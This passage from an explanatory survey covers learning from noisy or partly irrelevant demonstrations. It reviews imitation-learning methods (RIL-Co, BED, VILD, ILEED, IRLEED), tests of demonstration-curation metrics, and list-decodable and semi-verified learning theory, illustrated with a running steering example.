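*Robust Imitation Learning from Noisy Demonstrations* (2020) presents RIL-Co, an adversarial method that assumes α is above 0.5. As in GAIL, the imitator trains against a classifier, but this classifier compares the demonstrations with both the imitator's behaviour and demonstrations it has already labelled as bad, a technique called *pseudo-labelling*. A classifier that learns from its own labels can reinforce its mistakes, so RIL-Co trains two classifiers on different halves of the data, and each labels examples for the other.

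The loss must be *symmetric*, meaning that the loss for calling an example good and the loss for calling it bad always add up to the same constant. If ν is the share of relevant behaviour in the comparison set, a short calculation then gives

expected loss = (α − ν) × (expected loss on correctly labelled data) + a constant.

As long as α is larger than ν, the classifier that minimises the loss on the mixed data also minimises it on correctly labelled data. If α is smaller, minimising the loss on the mixed data maximises it on correctly labelled data, so the classifier learns to score the irrelevant behaviour higher. If half of the comparison set comes from the imitator and the other half consists of irrelevant demonstrations, ν is 0.5 once the imitator has mastered the task, so α must be above 0.5.

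In the steering example, α is 0.1. The sign would flip if the imitator turned left more than 20% of the time, even if every pseudo-label were correct. The pseudo-labels would probably be wrong too, since a classifier trained on 90 right turns and 10 left turns tends to rate the left turns as less typical. The experiments covered noise rates of up to about 40%, which is within the range the assumption allows.

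*Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations* (Sasaki and Yamashina, 2021) presents a method that needs neither labels nor practice in the environment. It clones all the demonstrations, then repeatedly clones them again, weighting each recorded action by the probability that the previous policy gave it. Each round shifts weight from rare actions to common ones. The method assumes that the expert departs from the best policy only with a small probability ε at each step.

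The method amplifies whichever action is most common, whether that helps or hurts. In the steering example, the first policy turns right 90% of the time. In the second round, each right turn has a weight of 0.9 and each left turn 0.1, so the new policy turns right 98.8% of the time. After five rounds, the number Sasaki and Yamashina used, the odds favor a right turn by 59,049 to 1. With the scattered data, if every band 0.2 units wide counts as a separate action, five rounds raise the relevant band's share from 12% to 99%.

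Sasaki and Yamashina tested the method on simulated bodies with ε of up to 0.5. In one comparison, the expert's score was set to 1 and random behaviour's to 0. A single cloned policy averaged 0.20 over four bodies, an ensemble of five cloned policies 0.44, and an ensemble trained with the new weights 0.75. They acknowledge that the method can settle on the wrong behaviour if ε is large or the bad actions are tightly clustered. Consistent with this, the method did worse when the bad action was always the same than when it was random.

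Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, add learned weights to GAIL. The weight of a demonstrated action is

w = [(1/D − 1) × π(a|s)]^(1/(β + 1)),

where D is the discriminator's output, π(a|s) is the probability that the imitator takes that action, and β is a setting. An action gets a high weight if the discriminator is confident that it came from a demonstration and the imitator often takes it. Wang and colleagues expect good demonstrations to cluster and mistakes to differ from one another, so they hope that bad demonstrations will not attract high weights even when they are in the majority.

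The 90 right turns violate this assumption. Training starts with equal weights, so in the ideal case the imitator first learns to turn right 90% of the time, and D is 0.5 for every action. At β = 1, a right turn then has a weight of 0.95 and a left turn has a weight of 0.32. The left turns' share of the total weight falls from 10% to 3.6%, and later rounds would shrink it further.

In practice, the method worked on some datasets made up mostly of poor demonstrations. Wang and colleagues mixed demonstrations from a fully trained policy with others from earlier in its training. When a third of the data for a simulated ant came from the fully trained policy, the imitator travelled 173 units, compared with 123 for GAIL without weights. The method also beat GAIL when that share was a quarter, but both failed when it was an eighth. The poorer demonstrations were unreliable but still relevant. The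 partly trained ants were learning to run in the same direction as the fully trained one, so their data was partly useful, and they had probably not yet settled into one consistent way of moving.

In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) say that both robust imitation learning and Wang and colleagues' method need most of the data to be optimal demonstrations. The ant results suggest that this requirement is less strict for learned weights when the poor data is partly useful. Pan and colleagues' own method avoids the requirement, but it uses extra information: who recorded each demonstration and at least one answer from an expert.

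### A test with people new to robots

Most of these experiments use artificial errors. Sojib and Begum (2024), in *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, collected real ones from 15 people with no previous exposure to robotics, who steered robot arms by tilting a phone. Twelve of them recorded 25 demonstrations of each of three simulated tasks: lifting a block, moving a can, and a task called Square. Five recorded 20 demonstrations of each of two tasks on a real arm, closing a drawer and moving a spoon into a cup. The paper reports a total of 1,200 demonstrations, although these figures add up to 1,100.

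The BED filter trains a cloned policy while learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each whole demonstration. It minimises the policy's weighted error, with a penalty if the weights do not add up to a chosen share m of the data. Without that penalty, the filter could reduce the error to zero by giving every demonstration a weight of 0. Another term lowers the weight of demonstrations whose path differs from the average path. At the end, the filter rounds each weight to 0 or 1 and keeps only the demonstrations weighted 1.

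Sojib and Begum state two assumptions: correct demonstrations outnumber incorrect ones, and they are more consistent with one another. Both fail in the steering example. With m at 0.9, the filter would discard the ten left turns. Setting m to 0.1, the true share of correct demonstrations, doesn't help, because any ten right turns are as consistent with one another as the ten left turns. Training also starts with equal weights, which puts the first policy at 0.8, much closer to the right turns.

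In the main tests, 20% of the demonstrations were incorrect. The table gives the results when these were failed attempts by novices.

| Task | Incorrect demonstrations missed | Success, all data correct | Success, 20% incorrect | Success after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 1 of 20 | 99% | 71% | 90% |
| Can | 4 of 30 | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Square | 7 of 20 | 57% | 23% | 52% |
| Drawer | 2 of 14 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
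| Spoon | 1 of 20 | 100% | 20% | 100% |

The filter recovered most of the loss on every task. However, the correct demonstrations for four of the tasks came from a single expert, the paper's first author, and those for Square came from an existing dataset. BED may therefore have partly learned to distinguish one person's style from everyone else's. In a real home, the correct demonstrations would come from novices too and would probably be less uniform.

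The filter did worst on deliberate errors. Over the five tasks, it missed 8 of 104 demonstrations in which novices struggled but finished, 15 of 104 in which they failed, and 27 of 104 in which someone, usually the expert, failed on purpose. On the can task, it missed 13 of 30 deliberate errors. Sojib and Begum explain that these demonstrations may pursue a different goal but are otherwise efficient. Many of these skilled but irrelevant demonstrations passed the filter even when they made up only a fifth of the data.

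A poor choice of m can also discard good data. If engineers set the filter to reject 60 of 150 demonstrations and only 15 are bad, it must reject about 45 good ones. In a separate test on the can task, Sojib and Begum dropped this setting and relied on the consistency of actions and paths. With 10–40% of the data incorrect, the filter then missed at most five bad demonstrations and rejected two or three good ones. They did not test it with a majority of incorrect demonstrations.

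### Tests with heavier contamination

In *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics*, Bedi (2026) compared seven ways of scoring demonstrations in a simple simulator where a robot picks up an object and carries it to a goal. In each test, 40% of the demonstrations were defective. Some tests used scattered faults, such as shaky movements or recordings that ended early. In others, every defective demonstration had the same fault: the robot opened its gripper and dropped the object on the way.

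Bedi measured how often a metric scores a random clean demonstration above a random defective one, so 50% is chance. An isolation forest, which is an outlier detector, reached 97% on the scattered faults but 54% on the repeated one. It uses summaries of the robot's actions, which reveal shaking but not where the robot let go. A metric that also compares each demonstration's states with those of its nearest neighbours reached 87% on the scattered faults and 86% on the repeated one.

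With the repeated fault, a policy trained on all the data succeeded in 36% of trials, and one trained only on clean demonstrations succeeded in 63%. Filtering by nearest neighbours raised the success rate from 36% to 48%. A metric that compares each demonstration with the average behaviour across the dataset detected the fault fairly well, at 76%, but using it to filter the data produced a policy that succeeded in only 37% of trials. Bedi suggests that averaging dilutes the signal, while comparing close neighbours preserves more of it. A filter that favours smooth movements scored defective demonstrations above clean ones, and the resulting policy succeeded in 27% of trials.

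These success rates are rough because Bedi ran each test with only three random seeds. He also chose the repeated fault partly because it would be hard to detect with action-based metrics. But the results show that a filter can fail when a minority of demonstrations share the same fault. Bedi attributes this to the fault being a systematic error, which does not average out.

*What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy* (2026) raised the defective share to 80% in a more realistic simulated pick-and-place task. Of the seven metrics, the one that was best at detecting defects produced the worst policy. Two metrics with mediocre detection scores produced policies within three percentage points of one trained with perfect filtering. Five of the seven had inflated detection scores when defective and successful recordings differed in length, because they could detect the difference in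 length instead of the defect.

Filtering can therefore work even when four fifths of the data is bad. One possible reason is that some metrics, such as smoothness, do not depend on what most of the data looks like. But such a metric helps only if it separates good demonstrations from bad ones. In the steering example, the left and right turns are equally smooth and long, so filtering on either property would not pick out the ten cars to follow.

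*CUPID* (2025) also found that choosing demonstrations by intuitive measures of quality sometimes leads to worse policies than choosing them at random. Its method runs the trained policy, records how well it does, and uses the results to estimate how much each demonstration helped or harmed it. What counts as good then no longer depends on what most of the demonstrations show, but someone has to supply a measure of success. Whether the demonstrations alone could ever be enough is a separate, mathematical question, which depends on what the learner may assume about the irrelevant data.

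### Losing rare but correct behaviour

Outlier filters can also do harm when nearly all the data is good. Suppose a car learns from 1,000 trips, and in ten of them a pedestrian steps into the road and the driver brakes hard. A filter that drops the 1% of trips least like the rest may remove these ten. The policy's average error would then fall, and a test on ordinary trips would show no problem, but the car would have no examples of an emergency stop to learn from.

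In principle, the learner could compare each action only with actions in similar situations. All ten drivers braked when a pedestrian stepped out, so braking would count as normal there. But a model with only ten such examples learns them slowly, and early in training it still predicts that the car will drive on. Its errors on the emergencies are then among the largest in the dataset, so a filter applied at this stage will drop them.

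Unusual demonstrations can be useful even when they are clumsy. Sojib and Begum cite an earlier dataset in which inefficient demonstrations made a policy more robust, mainly by covering more states. A learner trained on examples of recovery from a bad position has some guidance when it ends up there itself.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Anomaly Guided Policy Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, partly reverse the usual rule by treating unfamiliar states as promising. Their learner practises in the environment and receives a bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

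bonus = (how unusual the next state is for the learner) × (how typical the action is of the demonstrations).

As the learner masters the common behaviour, the states that behaviour leads to grow familiar and the bonus for reaching them shrinks. The learner then has more incentive to try behaviour it has not mastered. But the second factor still works against an emergency stop that appears in only ten trips, because it measures how typical an action is of the demonstrations as a whole.

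The method also relies on the true reward from the environment. Skidding into a ditch and making an emergency stop are equally unfamiliar to a careful driver, so the learner needs that reward to tell which was a mistake.

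## Can the data alone ever show which part of it is relevant?

If half or more of the data may be irrelevant, the data alone cannot always show which part is relevant, because an irrelevant group can be just as consistent as the relevant one. But a learner can often narrow the answer to a short list, and a few trusted examples may then be enough to choose from it. Mathematicians have proved this for fairly simple tasks, mainly estimating an average, but their theorems do not cover a robot that learns a whole sequence of actions.

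### Why no algorithm can always choose

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, explain the limit with a symmetry argument. Suppose half the data is relevant (α = 1/2) and the irrelevant half looks the same except for a shift. For example, 50 recorded cars steer left at angles around −1 and 50 steer right at angles around +1, with the same scatter in both groups. The correct answer is −1 if the left turns are relevant and +1 if the right turns are. The recordings are identical in both cases, so any algorithm gives the same answer and is wrong in at least one of them. More recordings don't help, because both groups grow equally.

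When α, the relevant fraction of the data, is smaller, there can be more plausible answers. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017) point out in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* that a dataset can consist of 1/α well-separated groups, each of which could be the relevant one. At α = 0.1, there can be ten such groups, each giving a defensible answer.

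### Asking for a short list

Charikar and colleagues therefore do not require a single answer in *list-decodable learning*. The algorithm returns at most m answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate to within a stated error, but does not identify which. In *semi-verified learning*, the learner must return one answer, but it also receives a few data points known to come from the relevant source. In both models, the irrelevant data can be anything, including points that a saboteur chose after looking at the relevant ones.

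In the earlier example, ten relevant cars all steer at −1 among 90 irrelevant ones. If the 90 all steer at +1, trimming and the median both give +1. A list-decodable method returns both −1 and +1, and one trusted trip to the right destination shows which is right. If the 90 instead steer at angles scattered evenly between −4.5 and 4.5, only one cluster of ten or more cars fits into a window 0.2 wide, so the list has a single entry. The data alone is then enough, provided the learner knows that at least a tenth of the cars are relevant and that the relevant cars steer almost alike.

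A list can also include the 10 relevant cars when 11 irrelevant ones agree with one another, whereas choosing the densest cluster would select the irrelevant ones.

### Why misleading data stands apart

A short list can work because irrelevant data can shift the answer far only if it looks different from the relevant data. If 10 relevant cars steer at −1, the right answer, and 90 irrelevant cars steer at −0.9, the average is −0.91, which is close. If the irrelevant cars steer at +1 instead, the average moves to 0.8, but those cars form a separate cluster.

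Charikar and colleagues turn this into a proof for data whose average is stable, meaning that every sizeable piece of the relevant data has nearly the same average as all the relevant data. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 data points are relevant, so the relevant fraction α is 0.1. A sizeable piece is then at least α²/2 of the dataset, or 50 points, and its average must lie within a distance ε of the average of all 1,000.

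The learner finds a group of at least 1,000 points with this property and puts it on a list. It then keeps adding such groups, each sharing at most 50 points with every group already on the list, until it finds no more. Because the groups overlap so little, the data can contain at most 2/α of them, which is 20 here. When the search ends, the relevant group must share at least 50 points with some group on the list, since the learner would otherwise have added it. The average of the shared points is within ε of both groups' averages, so those two averages are within 2ε of each other and the list contains a good answer.

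Checking every possible group would take far too long, so practical methods need to get a similar result faster. When most of the data is good, a standard filter finds a direction in which the data varies too much and removes the points furthest from the median in that direction. When less than half is good, the median may lie in an irrelevant group. Diakonikolas and colleagues instead use a *multifilter*, which splits the data into several overlapping subsets and guarantees that at least one is cleaner than the original. After enough rounds, this leaves a list of roughly 1/α subsets. They designed the method for Gaussian data, which follows a bell curve in every direction. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation via Iterative Multi-Filtering* (2020) extends it to data with limited variance, using an algorithm whose running time grows with the square of the number of data points.

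### How accurate the list is

For estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues prove that a list of order 1/α candidates contains one whose distance from the true average is at most

C × σ × √(log(2/α) / α),

where C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The relevant points must be independent draws from one distribution, and their standard deviation must be at most σ in every direction. If each point consists of d numbers, the dataset needs at least d/α points. The algorithm also needs a value for α, although an underestimate will do, at the price of a longer list and a larger error. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

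The factor 1/√α follows from the argument about stable groups. If a piece makes up a fraction q of a group, its average differs from the group's by at most σ/√q. The smallest sizeable piece is a fraction α/2 of the relevant data, so ε is at most σ√(2/α), and the error 2ε is at most about 2.8σ/√α.

Suppose a dataset contains 1,200 recorded trips, each described by 100 steering angles along the route, and 9% of the trips are relevant, the same share as in the swimmer experiment by Cao and colleagues. Among the relevant trips, each angle varies independently by about 1 degree. The distance between two trips is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their angles.

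With α = 0.09, the list has roughly 1/0.09, or 11, candidates. The factor 1/√α is about 3.3, or 5.9 with the logarithm included, and the error bound multiplies this factor by a constant. With the constant of 2.8 from the stable-group argument, the best candidate is guaranteed to be within 9.4 degrees of the relevant average. A single relevant trip typically lies √100, or 10, degrees from that average, so the guarantee is hardly better than copying one relevant trip.

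The comparison changes when each trip contains more angles. With 10,000 angles per trip, a single trip lies about 100 degrees from the average, while the guarantee stays at 9.4 degrees. The dataset then needs about 111,000 trips.

*List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) notes that the best possible error for a list of this length is of order 1/√α, without the logarithm. A smaller error requires further assumptions about the relevant data. Diakonikolas and colleagues work out the best possible errors under several such assumptions. The table gives these errors in units of σ, omitting constants.

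| Assumption about the relevant data | Best error | α = 0.09 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited variance | 1/√α | 3.3 | 10 |
| Limited fourth moments (extreme values are rarer) | α^(−1/4) | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian with known variance | √log(1/α) | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that, for Gaussian data, a large class of algorithms needs rapidly growing resources as the target error shrinks towards the value in the last row.

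### Moving between lists and trusted points

A method for one model can be converted into a method for the other. Charikar and colleagues expect the learner to need on the order of log m verified points to choose one answer from a list of m candidates. The logarithm appears because a few points can rule out many candidates. Suppose that each additional verified point halves the chance that a given wrong candidate beats the right one. If α falls from 0.09 to 0.009, the list grows from 11 candidates to 111, so the right candidate must beat 110 wrong ones instead of 10. Three or four more verified points make up for this.

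Conversely, suppose a method needs k verified points and the learner has none. The learner can draw k points at random from the untrusted data and treat them as verified. All k are relevant with probability about α^k, so among roughly (1/α)^k such draws, one is likely to contain only relevant points. Running the method on every draw therefore produces a list of answers that likely includes a good one. At α = 0.09, each missing verified point makes the list about 11 times longer, so the learner needs about 11 draws for k = 1, about 1,400 for k = 3 and about 29 billion for k = 10.

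These conversions give an accurate estimate only if the list contains an accurate candidate. If all the candidates are several σ from the true average, the trusted points can only help us pick the closest one.

### When each person answers several questions

The learner can cope with a much smaller relevant fraction if each person supplies several answers. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider a large set of n yes-or-no questions. Each evaluator answers r of them, chosen at random. A fraction α of the evaluators are good, meaning that each of their answers is wrong independently with probability p, which is below one half. The others can answer however they like. The learner also receives the true answers to some randomly chosen questions. With enough evaluators, it can recover nearly all the other answers if

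α > 1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If good evaluators never err and answer ten questions each, α only has to exceed 1/1,024. If they err 10% of the time, it has to exceed about 1/357. At α = 0.09, four questions each are enough if good evaluators never err, and five are enough if they err 10% of the time.

The proof counts patterns of answers. Any r yes-or-no questions have 2^r possible patterns, so two questions have four (yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes and no-no). If good evaluators never err and α is above 1/2^r, the correct pattern occurs more than 1/2^r of the time. At least one other pattern must then occur less than 1/2^r of the time, and the learner can rule it out. Once the learner has done this for every set of r questions, only a limited number of substantially different answer sheets remain, and the true answers it has are enough to choose among them.

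If α is exactly 1/2^r, the bad evaluators can supply all the other patterns equally often, so that every pattern is equally common and the data contains no information. When each evaluator answers one question, this happens at α = 1/2, as in the symmetry argument.

Meister and Valiant illustrate the result with market research. A company has many customers' opinions of its products, but it does not know which customers are students. It could recover the students' opinions of nearly all its products by hiring some students to rate a small random selection. The other customers' answers, though not wrong, are irrelevant to what students like, so the result covers relevance as well as reliability.

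However, the number of evaluators has to be of order n^r, which is about 10¹² for 1,000 products and four ratings per evaluator. The number of true answers needed does not depend on n, but it can still be large. The fast algorithm needs a number of true answers of order 4^r divided by the permitted share of errors. For r = 4 and 5% errors, this is about 5,000, more than the 1,000 products in the example. A slower method needs only a few hundred. All these estimates leave out constant factors.

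### Crowds with an adversarial majority

An engineer who hires a crowd can choose the questions and ask many workers the same one. Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, use both options to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into two classes, when most workers are adversarial. The remaining fraction α of the workers answer each question wrongly with probability at most η, which must be below α/16. The learner can also consult a trusted expert who is always right.

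Even if all the adversarial workers cooperate, only they and the good workers who err will support a wrong answer. Together they make up at most a fraction 1 − (1 − η)α of the crowd, where α is the fraction of good workers and η is their error rate. For α = 0.2 and η = 0.01, that is 80.2%, so an answer that 85% of the workers agree on must be correct.

If only 70% agree, the learner asks the expert and removes every worker who was wrong. This removes 70% of the crowd if the majority was wrong and 30% if the minority was. Good workers are rarely wrong, so most of them stay, and their share of the crowd grows with repeated tests. The adversarial workers can either answer correctly, which helps the learner, or answer wrongly and risk removal.

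Zeng and Shen prove that this can produce a classifier with as low an error rate as the engineer wants. The number of questions the learner must ask the expert depends on α. Neither that number nor the average number of workers the learner must ask about each item depends on the size of the training set.

They also prove a version in which workers mostly compare two items instead of classifying one. Someone who struggles to say whether they like a restaurant may still be able to say which of two they prefer. Comparisons greatly reduce the number of direct classifications the learner needs, but the same kind of limit on errors applies to them.

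That limit is strict, since at α = 0.09 a good worker may err at most about once in 178 questions. Every question must also have a correct answer that the expert knows. The adversarial workers can corrupt only the answers, because the engineer chooses the questions. In a set of recorded demonstrations, by contrast, irrelevant demonstrators determine both the situations and the actions, and the learner usually cannot test them in new situations.

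### A longer list for a smaller error

With a list of about 1/α candidates, the error grows as α shrinks, however much data there is. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list can bring the error down to any chosen level ε. Their result applies to Gaussian data that varies independently by exactly one unit in every direction. The list needs

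L = exp(c × log²(1/α) / ε²)

candidates, where c is a constant. They prove that no method can manage with a substantially smaller exponent. The length of the list does not depend on how many numbers each data point contains. With trusted data, a single answer with error ε needs a number of trusted points of order log L / ε².

The table shows what this means at α = 0.09 if both constants are set to 1.

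| Error ε | Candidates on the list | Trusted points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 330 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 12 billion | 93 |
| 0.1 | about 10²⁵² | 58,000 |

Trusted points alone would also give the average, but the number needed would grow roughly as d/ε², where d is how many numbers each data point contains and ε is the error. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.5, that is about 40,000 trusted points instead of 93.

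To achieve this saving, the algorithm of Chen and colleagues needs at least e^L untrusted points, which is about 10¹⁴³ for a list of length L = 330. They describe the method as efficient for fixed α and ε because its running time is then polynomial in d, but the degree of that polynomial grows with log L. The theorem shows that high accuracy is possible in principle, but nobody could run the algorithm at these settings.

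The assumption about the variance also matters. Charikar and colleagues consider Gaussian data for which the learner knows only an upper limit on the variance. At α = 0.09, even in a list of 2^(d−1) candidates, the closest one is at least 0.33σ from the true average half the time. To do better, a learner with trusted data needs at least (d − 2)/log₂(1/α) trusted points, or 29 for d = 100. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues assume that the variance is known exactly, which is seldom true of real demonstrations.

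### From averages to behaviour

Some of the theory goes beyond estimating averages, which is far from learning a policy. *List-decodable Covariance Estimation* (Ivkov and Kothari, 2022) presents an algorithm that estimates how the relevant data varies in every direction, and derives from it a method for linear regression. This is the closest of these results to behavioural cloning, since cloning a driver whose steering is a weighted sum of speed, position and so on is a linear regression. However, the number of data points must be at least d raised to a power that grows with 1/α. If that power were 1/α, cloning a driver who responds to ten quantities would require more than 10¹¹ data points at α = 0.09.

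The theorems don't cover deep networks, whose training losses are not convex in the network's weights. The general result of Charikar and colleagues requires a convex loss, which has no local minima worse than the best solution, and their result on short lists requires a stronger form of convexity. Even for a simple linear classifier, they call their bound essentially vacuous. It allows an excess loss of order 1/√α, or 3.3 at α = 0.09, while a classifier that always gives both classes equal probability has a loss of only 0.69.

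A brief literature search found no list-decodable guarantee for learning a policy or a reward function, though two methods have related aims. Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, weight each demonstration during cloning so that the learner can exclude adversarial ones, but their method returns one policy instead of a list. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, learn a reward function from comparisons and treat wrong answers as rare outliers. Their guarantee requires the share of wrong answers to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. It does not cover a fixed share of wrong answers, let alone a majority.

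The theorems are harder to apply to sequential behaviour because they assume that relevant data points are independent, while each state in a demonstration depends on the one before. Treating a whole trip as one data point, as in the example with 100 steering angles, avoids this problem. But the average trip doesn't specify what the car should do once it has left the recorded path. And if the relevant drivers pass an obstacle on different sides, their average may go straight into it.

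The theorems also don't provide a way to correct errors that the relevant demonstrators share. The accurate candidate on the list is close to the average of the relevant data, whether or not that average is good behaviour. If all the novices in slow cars make the same detour on the way to the harbour, the accurate candidate includes the detour, and checking it against trusted trips by the same novices will confirm it. Even a learner that knew exactly which demonstrations were relevant would still have to separate what those drivers wanted from their mistakes.

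## Can a learner estimate how reliable each demonstrator is?

A learner can estimate how reliable each demonstrator is if the data identify who recorded each demonstration and the demonstrators err independently. Three methods make these estimates by assuming a particular pattern of error and fitting it to the data. But the estimates measure agreement with whatever behaviour best explains the whole dataset, so a large group that consistently pursues another goal can look expert. A 2026 method replaces the estimates with declared limits on how badly each demonstrator performs, which must be correct.

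### What names add

If a learner knows who drove, it can pool each driver's errors to estimate how reliable that driver is. A driver who makes forty wrong turns in a hundred is probably unreliable, which casts doubt on the other sixty turns too, whereas a single wrong turn would reveal little.

It can do so even without knowing which turns were wrong. In an invented example, three drivers pass the same junctions, each with two exits. Anna takes the correct exit 95% of the time, Ben and Carl 60%, and their errors are independent. A majority vote finds the correct exit only 82% of the time, so the learner should follow Anna alone. It can identify her from how often the drivers agree. Anna agrees with each of the others at 59% of junctions, while Ben and Carl agree with each other at 52%. If p is the share of junctions where Anna is correct, and A is the rate at which two drivers agree, then

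(2p − 1)² = (2A(Anna, Ben) − 1) × (2A(Anna, Carl) − 1) / (2A(Ben, Carl) − 1) = 0.18 × 0.18 / 0.04 = 0.81,

which gives p = 0.95. The same rates would also fit if Anna were correct 5% of the time and the others 40%, so the learner has to assume that the drivers do better than chance.

In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) trace this approach to 1979 work on estimating the error rates of people who label data. They point out that demonstrations are harder to compare than labels because two demonstrators may never visit the same state, each action affects which states come next, and the best policy may take different actions in the same state.

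### Noise of a different size for each person

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, assume that every demonstrator intends the best action at every step but carries it out imprecisely:

recorded action = intended action + Gaussian noise of size σₖ for demonstrator k.

The noise level σₖ is small for an expert and large for an amateur. The learner has only the recorded actions. Given the intended actions, it could measure each person's noise, and given the noise, it could estimate the intended actions. It therefore alternates between estimating the noise and estimating the intended actions.

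In each round, the learner first guesses the intended action behind each recorded one by compromising between the recorded action and what its current reward function favours. Suppose a recorded car steers at +1, while the reward function favours steering around −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess of the intended steering is 0.6 if the driver's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and −0.6 if it has a standard deviation of 2. The learner then updates the noise estimates, adjusts the reward function to favour the intended actions over its own policy's behaviour, and improves the policy by reinforcement learning. It learns a reward function to avoid the covariate shift that affects cloning.

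Low-quality demonstrations contribute little to the reward estimate, so VILD can also sample demonstrators in proportion to their estimated precision. Tangkaratt and colleagues tested this on four simulated bodies, with ten demonstrators that followed a trained policy with different amounts of noise. The noise matched VILD's assumption in one set of tests, and in the other it changed over time and grew with the size of the action, as it does in human movement. The table shows returns after training.

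| Body | VILD, matching noise | VILD, mismatched noise | Best earlier method, mismatched noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4,559 | 4,394 | 2,664 |
| Ant | 3,719 | 3,396 | 1,357 |
| Walker | 3,470 | 3,115 | 1,041 |
| Humanoid | 3,781 | 4,600 | 4,212 |

The mismatch lowered VILD's performance by 4–10% on three of the bodies. On the humanoid, VILD did better with mismatched noise, though its results there varied widely between runs. Without sampling by precision, the mismatch lowered performance by 25–42%. With matching noise, VILD ranked the demonstrators accurately and estimated their noise well, except for the least skilled.

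Tangkaratt and colleagues suggest that a wrong noise model does little harm to the estimates of expertise, but they tested only a mild mismatch. In both sets of tests, the noise scattered actions around the best one, so errors still averaged out. No demonstrator erred consistently in one direction or had a different goal.

### Skill that depends on the situation

VILD gives each person one level of noise, but someone may be good at parking and bad at merging. The method of Beliaev and colleagues, ILEED, allows for this. It models demonstrator i's policy as a blend of the best policy π* and random choice among all available actions:

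πᵢ(a|s) = ρᵢ(s) × π*(a|s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / (number of actions).

ILEED computes the expertise ρᵢ(s) from two lists of numbers, one for the skills that state s calls for and one for the skills that demonstrator i has. It multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the products and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. It learns the policy and both sets of lists together by making the recorded actions as probable as possible. A better policy improves the expertise estimates, which in turn improve the policy. If every ρ is 1, the method reduces to behavioural cloning.

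Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three situations, three actions and two demonstrators. In the first situation, which calls for one skill, the best policy takes action 1 in 80% of cases. The first demonstrator does the same, but the second takes it in only 40%. The third situation calls for another skill, and the demonstrators' roles are reversed. Cloning averages the two demonstrators and chooses the main action 60% of the time, while ILEED recovers the best policy's rate of 80%.

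Recordings of the first situation alone would also fit a policy that takes action 1 in 90% of cases, if the first demonstrator's expertise there were 0.82. The middle situation, which requires both skills, rules this out. If the first demonstrator's expertise were only 0.82 in the first situation, their known weakness in the third would put their expertise in the middle one at about 0.44. They would then take action 1 there at least 19% of the time, but they never do. Beliaev and colleagues prove that such links between situations can identify the best policy. Their proof assumes the learner already knows which skills each state requires, which they acknowledge is hard to learn when the demonstrators leave some states unexplored.

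In one simulated test, one of ten demonstrators was competent and the other nine acted almost at random. In an environment with obstacles, where the highest possible score was 1, ILEED scored 0.91, cloning 0.18 and GAIL −0.82. ILEED could learn from so little good data because random demonstrators do not agree with one another. But on a task that involved unlocking a door, GAIL, which could practise in the environment, scored 0.96 and ILEED 0.57.

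The gains on human data were smaller. Six people of varying skill steered a robot arm to place a square nut on a rod. Over seven mixtures of their demonstrations, ILEED succeeded in 66.4% of trials on average, compared with 61.6% for a strong form of cloning. When the training data included all six people, both methods succeeded in 78% of trials. On chess endgames, ILEED correctly ranked five groups of players by expertise without seeing their ratings, but its estimates ranged only from 0.921 to 0.933.

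Letting a demonstrator's expertise vary with the state helped ILEED in only one of the four experiments. In that experiment, three demonstrators faced three tasks in a row, and each was expert at one task and acted almost at random in the others. ILEED scored 0.70, compared with 0.44 for the best demonstrator and 0.10 for behavioral cloning. It scored 0.19 with a single expertise level per person, and 0.10 when it wasn't told who gave each demonstration. Beliaev and colleagues found no benefit from varying expertise in the other three experiments, so they used one level per person there.

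### People who misjudge the goal

VILD and ILEED both treat a poor demonstrator as a noisy expert. A driver who avoids the motorway because of one bad jam may still drive consistently, so that description doesn't fit them. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, therefore give each demonstrator two parameters, the precision βᵢ from the Boltzmann formula and a personal deviation εᵢ from the true reward r. The demonstrator then acts on r + εᵢ.

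The IRLEED method first predicts how each demonstrator would behave under the current estimates and compares the prediction with the recordings. If a driver uses the motorway less than predicted, the learner lowers the value of motorways in that driver's personal deviation. It also lowers their value in the shared reward, where it sums the corrections for all drivers and gives precise drivers more weight. If the recorded trips score better than the predicted ones under the driver's own estimated reward, the learner raises its estimate of that driver's precision. It then repeats the process with the updated estimates.

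Beliaev and Pedarsani first tested IRLEED in a simple grid world with five demonstrators at a time. It improved on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning by an average of 30% across 121 combinations of demonstrator precision and bias. In a simulated moon landing with imprecise and biased demonstrators, IRLEED reached 134% of the best demonstrator's return without practising in the environment, while ILEED reached 84%.

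Another IRLEED experiment combined recordings of a trained policy playing two Atari games with recordings of people playing them, which differed in colour and timing. The human recordings were nearly useless alone, but adding them to the policy's recordings raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910 in *Space Invaders* and from 8,049 to 9,336 in *Qbert*. Without a model of each demonstrator, the same underlying algorithm barely benefited, scoring 755 and 8,182 on the combined data.

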